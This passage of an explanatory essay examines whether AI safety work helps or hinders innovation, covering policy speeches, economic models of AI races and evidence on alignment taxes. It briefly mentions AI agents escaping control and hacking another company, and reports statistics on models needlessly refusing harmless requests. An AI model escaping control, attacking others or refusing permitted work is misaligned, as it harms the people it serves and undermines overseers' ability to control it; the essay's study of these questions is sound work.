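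Safety can support innovation by preventing serious accidents, which could harm the whole industry as well as their victims if frightened customers leave and governments respond with hurried laws. In July, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). In November, Burnham responded quickly to a much smaller incident, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably enabled. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised to consider bringing government services under new security rules.

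Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost of a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies at about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. Losses on that scale would wipe out many of the gains from adopting AI. But the remedy in Costa Rica would have been better computer security, so the case supports spending on defences more than it supports rules for AI developers. Wiaterek and colleagues also put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. That figure is unreliable, because Africa's economies produced more than $2 trillion that year, which would make $4.12 billion well under 1%.

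The argument about disasters is the hardest to test, because severe AI accidents are rare and nobody can observe the ones that safety work prevented. Other industries provide some evidence on whether accidents reduce investment across a whole industry, including in companies that did nothing wrong, and whether earlier safety measures make such accidents less likely.

Some safety work improves what customers buy. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful, and a bank might be willing to use an agent that resists hackers. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that technology works better in poorer countries if its designers have prepared for local dangers. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank told the New Delhi meeting that developers should invest in safety from the design phase instead of adding protection afterwards. In the worked example, that might reduce the cost of safety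 from 8 to below 6, and the company would then do the work without a law requiring it.

This is easier to test than the other arguments, because researchers can measure a model's usefulness before and after a particular kind of safety work. The answer will probably differ by kind, since training a model to refuse dangerous questions can also make it refuse harmless ones.

### The case against safety rules

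JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He ranked AI with the steam engine and said its benefits would never arrive if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary" (Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). A year later in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar argument, saying that a focus on safety and speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

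Every safety step before release delays the product, and people go without it in the meantime. If the product is a medicine discovered with AI, some patients will die waiting for it. People don't protest the absence of a medicine they have never heard of, so politicians are likely to give more weight to harm from new products than to harm from their absence. This is an important argument for what the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls "permissionless innovation", under which developers may try something new without asking first. The institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts it with Europe's precautionary approach.

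Some safety tests delay development more than others. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the meeting in New Delhi about the Airbus A380, a very large plane that leaves turbulent air behind it. Researchers had to find out how far back other planes should stay, because following too closely would be dangerous and staying too far back would waste runway time at every landing. The research took a long time, but it replaced guesswork. For AI, companies and regulators could record how long each safety step takes, whether other work can continue meanwhile, and how often the step finds a serious fault. These records would help them distinguish worthwhile steps, such as a two-day test that sometimes stops a dangerous release, from poor ones, such as a six-month review that never finds anything.

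**Fixed costs.** Vance complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead. Legal work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A bill of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but a third of the budget of a startup that has raised $3 million.

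Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small firms, as California did when it limited its main duties to large frontier developers. An exemption only partly addresses Vance's objection, because a startup that builds on a large developer's model may pay more for it, and a startup may also avoid growing past the size limit. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the limit, before and after the law takes effect. If the larger ones launch fewer products or stop growing, Vance's objection applies even to a law with exemptions.

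**Protected incumbents.** Vance also suggested that the companies demanding the strictest rules are often those that already lead the market. When one of them asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask "whether it's for the benefit of the incumbent". His suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

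Executives who call for regulation may also be sincere, and a law can benefit both the public and the companies that asked for it. Their motives matter less than the details of the law they support. A law that exempts small competitors and imposes most of its costs on the largest developers is unlikely to be a trick to keep newcomers out, but one that requires every developer to buy an expensive licence might be. After a few years, the number of new companies in the market would be better evidence of whether the law keeps newcomers out than executives' statements.

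**Lost ground.** Vance expected the United States to attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending in 2028 because of its "open regulatory environment". Kratsios reported in 2026 that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on infrastructure in one year. A columnist for The Free Press, an American news site, contrasted this with Europe, which leads in regulation "but lacks an actual AI industry". That is an exaggeration, since Europe has Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but both are far smaller than the leading American companies.

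The comparison does not show that AI rules caused the gap. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, six months after Vance's speech, when American companies were already far ahead. Older laws such as the GDPR may have played a part, but so may America's larger venture capital funds and its chip industry. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that had similar prospects until a new rule applied to only one of them, or from records of which companies moved abroad and why.

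Competition can also discourage safety work where there is no law. A company that spends time on safety may lose customers to one that does not, a problem economists study with models of races.

Kratsios also objected on grounds of freedom more than growth. He argued that risk-focused "obsessions" become excuses for centralisation and so make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". Vance likewise objected to European rules on online misinformation. A powerful regulator could abuse its position, but this is a better argument against giving officials power over what AI systems say than against testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. To check how serious the risk of abuse is, one can look at how regulators have used the powers they already have.

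### Does a focus on safety hurt poorer countries?

Kratsios disagrees most directly with Wiaterek and colleagues about poorer countries. He said developing countries lack people with the skills to deploy AI and money for chips and power. The United States offered loans, export programmes and volunteers to help with this. Writing for Brookings, Wiaterek and colleagues see safety and security as "conditions for sustainable innovation" in these countries, because governments with few resources are less able to absorb a shock.

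Kratsios and the Brookings paper could both be right about different places. A clinic that cannot afford a computer gains nothing from a safer model, while a tax office that puts an insecure AI system in charge of its records could lose more than it saves. Evidence on why governments abandoned AI projects would help show which problem is more urgent. If they mostly lacked money or staff, it is the one Kratsios identified. If many projects failed after security breaches, or because the system did not work safely in local conditions, it is the one described in the Brookings paper.

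The same paper cites the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as an example of what happens when planners ignore local risks. Kratsios also uses nuclear power as a warning, but he describes it as a source of abundance that countries abandoned out of fear. Bataan can support either view, because the plant had serious safety problems and the government shelved it in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, when fear of nuclear power was at its height. Guterres named nuclear energy among the most trusted technologies, which is a doubtful example given that Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. To learn from nuclear power, one would need to know how much of its decline resulted from accidents, how much from the cost of rules, and how far the accidents led to those rules.

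### Where the two sides really differ

The American case is closer to the argument for complementarity than it sounds. In New Delhi, Kratsios called adoption the critical bottleneck for AI and said that it was limited in the United States mainly by a lack of trust and regulatory certainty. He also said that policies to safeguard the public interest, including regulatory ones, are "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He promoted American AI partly for its "robustness and security", and announced work on standards for AI agents to give the public confidence in them. In Paris, Vance said that his approach did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

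So the administration accepts that some kinds of safety, and some rules, help AI spread. It prefers rules for particular uses and industries, such as protection for children, and rejects international rules for frontier models. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote in September that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting faster development without government ground rules. That is a fair description of the diplomacy, but it doesn't show that their position is wrong.

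Much of the disagreement is about how likely severe harm is. In the worked example, the loss of 5 might be the average result of a 1-in-100 chance of losing 500. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to 0.5. The safety work is then worth 6.5 but costs 8, so society should not pay for it. When Kratsios calls such risks "speculative", he is in effect saying that the chance is close to zero. Someone who thinks it is much higher than 1 in 100 will support the same safety work even if it costs several times as much. The two sides can disagree in this way without either being hostile to innovation or indifferent to safety.

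Evidence can narrow this disagreement. Trials can measure how much a model helps people plan a biological attack, and incident reports can show how often agents escape control. Since Kratsios spoke in February, OpenAI's agents have hacked another company, which makes it harder to call every loss of control speculative. That incident does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, and Kratsios had not changed his position by September.

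### Safety that slows innovation

A safeguard may be worth having even if it slows innovation. Suppose a filter costs 1 to run and reduces the capable product's value from 14 to 12 because it sometimes blocks harmless requests. If it spares outsiders a loss of 5, society still gains 2. Safety and capability are not complementary here, because the filter makes the capable product less valuable to the company, which would remove the filter if it could.

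People already accept some limits on technology whether or not those limits improve it. Guterres told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone. He did not claim that this limit would make weapons better or armies more efficient, and few people would abandon it if someone proved that it made either worse.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has moved towards this position. On 1 October he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (PoliticsHome, 2026). Eleven days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he called the public's safety a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo,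 2026) reported that he also used the speech to tell developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that when technology changes the balance of power, the government must protect the people who are harmed, and needs expert institutions to do so. This argument would hold even if the inspectors had made cloth more expensive.

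Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes further. He told the New Delhi meeting that the leading companies were in a "cutthroat race" to build something smarter than themselves. He wanted development to slow until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe. Cormann also said that "occasionally we should slow down" to test and monitor systems, but he meant this largely as a way to build confidence in them. A short pause of that kind could speed up adoption later. Tallinn's slowdown could last many years, and only the size of the danger could justify it.

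Supporters of a slowdown have to count the benefits it would delay as well as the harm it would prevent. People waiting for a new medicine are outsiders too. If the filter in the example also held up research that was worth 4 to them, society would lose 2 by using it. Tallinn could reply that a delayed medicine still arrives, whereas nobody could undo a permanent loss of control over AI. But the medicine would arrive too late for people who die waiting for it.

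Whether safety and innovation are complementary is partly a factual question and partly a value judgement, because no experiment can determine how much risk a society should accept for faster progress. A slowdown is worth more if researchers use the time to make systems safer, and less if developers elsewhere carry on at full speed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide a little evidence on whether the time makes systems safer, since the company used the first pause to strengthen its safeguards but had to pause again the next month. For a longer slowdown, governments would need to decide beforehand which test results would allow development to resume. Otherwise supporters could always ask for more time, and opponents could declare the problem solved whenever the delay became expensive.

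## What do economic models say about racing and safety?

In most economic models of an AI race, competing developers take more risk than they would if the same rule applied to all of them, because the winner gets most of the reward while everyone shares the harm. The amount of extra risk depends mainly on whether safety work slows development, how much winning is worth, and whether rivals can check each other's promises. If safety work also makes a product perform better, competition can make developers safer. Economists chose most of the numbers in these models to illustrate an argument, so the direction of a result is more reliable than its size.

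### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and otherwise works.

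A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters in the race. When µ is large, skill usually decides the winner, but when it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at s = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. One considers cutting its safety by 0.01.

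1. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, which is 0.01.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e = 0.8, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.
3. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The gain is larger than the cost, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's own AI may fail. At s = 0.5, the gain and the cost are both 0.005, so neither team wants to change its safety level alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe.

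In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is lower. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

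In the model, less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. Knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close.

More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

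Later models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. But in the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), where disaster strikes if the competitors' activity passes an unknown threshold, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further ones make everyone less reckless. Merging AI companies is therefore not a reliable way to make a race safer.

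### Why a common rule changes a firm's choice

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams but do not calculate their effects. The two-team example can be extended to calculate them. In the table, each team still chooses whatever is best for itself unless a promise or rule prevents it.

| | Safety of A | Safety of B | Risk of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
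| No promise or rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A commits to full safety, and B can check | 1.00 | 0.82 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| B believes A's promise, but A secretly breaks it | 0.70 | 0.82 | 25% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| A rule binds both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If B can see that A will be completely safe, B has less need to cut corners, and its best choice of safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A wins only a third of the time, but its AI always works, so even A is better off than before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar result. As UChicago Harris (2026) summarised it, a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

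The promise fails if B cannot check it. Once B has relaxed, A would gain by secretly cutting its safety to 0.7. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe A, and both return to 0.5.

A binding rule leaves the teams' goals unchanged, but neither team loses ground by being safe, because its rival has to be equally safe. Each team would still gain about 0.04 of the value of a successful AI if it alone cheated, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed that. If a successful AI were worth $100 billion to a company, the expected penalty would have to exceed about $4 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter such a company, though losing access to a large market might.

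Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the same reasoning for three AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at one destroys the value of all three. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.083. Under a rule common to all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prize for arriving early. One of the labs still gets that prize if all three slow down together, so the industry as a whole gains nothing by racing for it.

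One lab's restraint achieves much less here than in the two-team example, because the other two labs still race each other. If one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three labs.

These figures depend on a starting risk of 75%, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, but Gan's method of fitting the model to a fast race stops working when the starting risk is below about 12%. The ideal rule in the main example is also close to a ban, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research and extends development from 18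 months to 69. Gan does not count what customers lose by waiting. The model is a good argument for binding every competitor, but these limits make it unreliable for deciding how strict the rule should be.

### Can firms slow down without a rule?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

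The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain a slow pace. If it is above 1, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms might settle into either racing or a slow pace. Both would prefer the slow pace, but neither can bring it about alone, because the other might keep racing.

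In that middle range, a summit could help even without enforcement. If a meeting convinces each firm that the other will slow down, slowing down becomes the best choice for both. Enforcement matters more when firms think the danger is low, which may be the usual case.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which players race even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the risk increases. The two models disagree mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms both earn profits throughout, so each has something to protect, whereas in the other model the winner takes nearly everything and the loser still suffers any catastrophe. Sharing enough of the prize would remove the suicide region, for example through windfall clauses, under which a company promises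 to give away part of its profits if it wins.

Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may release a product too early because they want to be first, or hold it back to learn from a rival's experience. A rule that slows every firm would be a mistake in a market where firms are already waiting for each other.

### How fast should society adopt a dangerous technology?

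Even without a race, society has to decide how quickly to use a technology that might cause a disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. As time passes without one, people become more confident that it won't.

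For a sector that the new technology suits as well as the old one, the condition for switching is:

Q_new − Q_old > μ × λ × η × [Q_old ÷ (ρ − g_old) + (d − 1) × Q_new ÷ (ρ − g_new)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q is the quality of each technology. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back afterwards. The brackets contain the long-run loss, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. The damage is d times the new technology's output. Each technology grows at its own rate g, and people discount the future at rate ρ.

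In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year, η is one half and ρ is 4%. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 35 years, the new technology is 23% better and μ has fallen to about 4.2%. With Q_old set to 1, the gain is 0.23. For a sector with d = 3, the long-run loss is about 226, which comes to about 0.23 when multiplied by 0.042 × 0.05 × 0.5. The two amounts are about equal, so the sector should switch at about that time.

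If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the same sector should wait about 48 years. Faster improvement lengthens the wait because, in the model, a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters little when the eventual benefits are huge. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. A sector that can always switch back (η = 0) should adopt as soon as the new technology is better.

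Firms switch too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In the slower-growth example, a firm that bore two-thirds of the damage would switch after about 29 years rather than 35. A tax on use that differed by sector could correct this. If regulators cannot set different taxes for different sectors, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making the most dangerous ones wait.

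The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and early experiments in a few sectors become more valuable.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings an annual risk δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until

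v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, so society should continue until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. With a risk of 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5, and society should not start.

How long it takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, society would use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Richer people gain less from extra consumption, so they should be more cautious. At γ = 2 and an annual risk of 2%, someone with half the average American's consumption would still want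 to go ahead. This may help explain why governments of poorer countries put access first, although extinction would affect everyone, whoever made the choice.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

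If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. The argument for developing AI quickly is therefore stronger when it is based on curing diseases than when it is based on economic growth. Caring more about future generations can favour either speed or caution, because they would benefit from longer lives but lose everything in an extinction.

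### What if safety work also improves performance?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it instead lowers the score by k units, the score is c − k × s, and teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose s = µ ÷ (k × e × n). In the two-team example, reducing k from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk from 50% to 37.5%, and at k = 0.5 the risk disappears. Making safety slow teams down less can therefore remove the risk, even if safety never speeds them up. If safety improves performance, k is negative and competition pushes every team towards complete safety.

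*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cuts safety although both would be better off if neither did. But here too, the argument applies only if aligning AI with human intentions slows the growth of its abilities.

In practice, safety work takes many forms, and a racing company would do the kinds that help it win and skip the rest. Companies may also respond to safer technology by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their original speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. The improvement still reduces risk, but by less than it would if a rule limited the labs' speed.

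For society as a whole, safety can complement innovation even if it slows the race. In Jones's example, cutting the annual risk from 2% to 1% turns a technology that nobody should use into one worth using for several years. The 2023 model leaves out spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most scenarios, even without counting future generations.

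### Is winning worth so much, and can rivals check?

A race is dangerous only if losing it is much worse than winning. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% when arriving early is half as decisive. Being first might matter less if customers could easily switch to a later, better model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as variable and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

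What governments believe the winner of an AI race would gain may matter more than what it would actually gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but warns that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Governments can therefore make a race more likely by talking about winning one.

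In these models, the effect of rivals knowing more about each other's capabilities depends on whether they can react to what they learn. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that this knowledge increases the danger, because its teams choose their safety once and can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. Their firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Their model is closer to the present industry, where companies release new AI models repeatedly. The longer a company can keep a new AI model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone reacts.

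Checking compliance also gets harder as a pause goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two rival powers that agree to stop advancing frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier increasingly quickly, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Such an agreement would need inspections from the start and a plan for what happens when cooperation is no longer sustainable.

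### Voluntary promises and partial agreements

These models suggest that competition will weaken voluntary promises, such as the one made in Seoul to hold back a dangerous AI model. But conditional promises, like those several companies have since adopted, can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each firm goes slowly knowing that the other will race if it doesn't. This requires that companies can quickly see whether a rival has sped up, and that the danger is high enough. A vague statement that a company may reconsider if others move ahead gives rivals little reason to go slowly.

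Audits alone would not remove the reason to race. The companies' White House accord of September 2026 requires internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan estimates that if the accord led labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would put the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it would be 4%.

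An agreement without the United States and China has a similar weakness, because most leading developers would still be racing each other. Its members can still influence the race by funding safety methods that any developer can use, which lowers the cost of safety for companies outside the agreement. If their AI safety institutes can also verify a company's promise, rivals have a reason to believe it, which reduces the risk from 50% to 12% in the two-team example. Neither measure requires either country to accept a limit, although verification requires the company to give testers access.

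## Has safety work made AI systems more useful?

Some safety work has made AI systems more useful, most clearly the training that taught language models to follow instructions. Other safety training has made models worse at reasoning or led them to refuse harmless requests, though researchers have found ways to reduce both problems. The evidence that safety work increases AI use by building trust is weaker, because use has grown quickly even though a majority of people call the technology untrustworthy.

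### Training on human feedback

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet. It wrote fluently but often failed to do what people wanted. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with a list of other story ideas.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to fix this in three steps:

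1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From these rankings, a second model learned to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. GPT-3 then practised on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, and reinforcement learning steered it towards answers that the second model scored highly.

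OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks where a model should use only the information it is given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

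The contractors worked for OpenAI and followed its instructions, so their taste may differ from the public's. A second group, who had not helped with the training, had similar preferences.

OpenAI trained models of three sizes, which allows a rough test of whether safety and capability are complementary in the strict sense. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With an ordinary question prompt, the training raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 28 for the middle one and 44 for the largest, so more capable models gained more from the same training. The pattern was less consistent with other prompts. When the researchers also told models to decline to answer unless they were certain, the middle-sized model gained most.

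### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's training also made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". The table gives scores (higher is better) for the largest model, which was given a few worked examples before each test.

| Test | GPT-3 | After training on feedback | With GPT-3's original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
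| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Continuing to train the model on some of its original training text recovered most of the losses, and people liked the answers just as much. This worked less well when the prompt contained no examples, where the model's DROP score stayed at about 15, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

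Ouyang and colleagues worried that if alignment greatly reduced a model's capabilities, people would have a reason to use unaligned models instead. Similarly, in the models of AI races, teams cut corners when safety slows them down.

### What does safety training cost reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. They used two sets of examples, one with short, direct refusals and the other with long reasoning about why a request might be harmful. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

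| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason had made it much more likely to give harmful answers. Training it on short refusals almost completely reversed this, but left it worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason. Training it on the longer examples halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

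Losing accuracy doesn't always make a model safer. Another model in the study, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the science questions after training on the longer examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These results come from fairly small models and a crude method, so they are a poor guide to the trade-offs between safety and usefulness that a frontier developer faces in late 2026. The measure of harm is also loose, as the paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a swear word in Spanish.

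Much of the safety tax seems to come from training on safety examples that don't resemble the model's own reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way of rewriting the examples so that they do. Compared with ordinary training on two sets of examples, this improved average accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% while keeping the safety gains. The less the examples resembled the model's own writing, the more reasoning ability it lost. This is consistent with a result from Huang and colleagues, whose DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science questions when trained on examples from a related DeepSeek model.

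The tax remains, though. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the known remedies still left a slight loss. In November 2026 researchers were still proposing new remedies, such as *SAVeR²* (2026), which picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model only for things a computer can check.

### Needless refusals

A model that refuses a harmless request is less useful and no safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models for needless refusals and for harmful answers. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help a user set up a website for debates about free speech. The table shows results for four of the models on one of the tests.

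| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two faults were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both, so a developer can keep a model safe without annoying users.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, seem to contradict this. They compared 53 models and found that those better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at accepting harmless ones. The results probably differ because the tests reward different things. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a model as safe if it answered a dangerous prompt without saying anything harmful, whereas tests of refusal mostly give credit for refusing. A model can do well on the first kind of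 test by keeping harmful content out of its answer, so it has less need to refuse.

OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a party or building a bomb. Older training taught models either to answer fully or to refuse. The newer method rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content according to its severity, so a model can explain the general principles and leave out the dangerous details.

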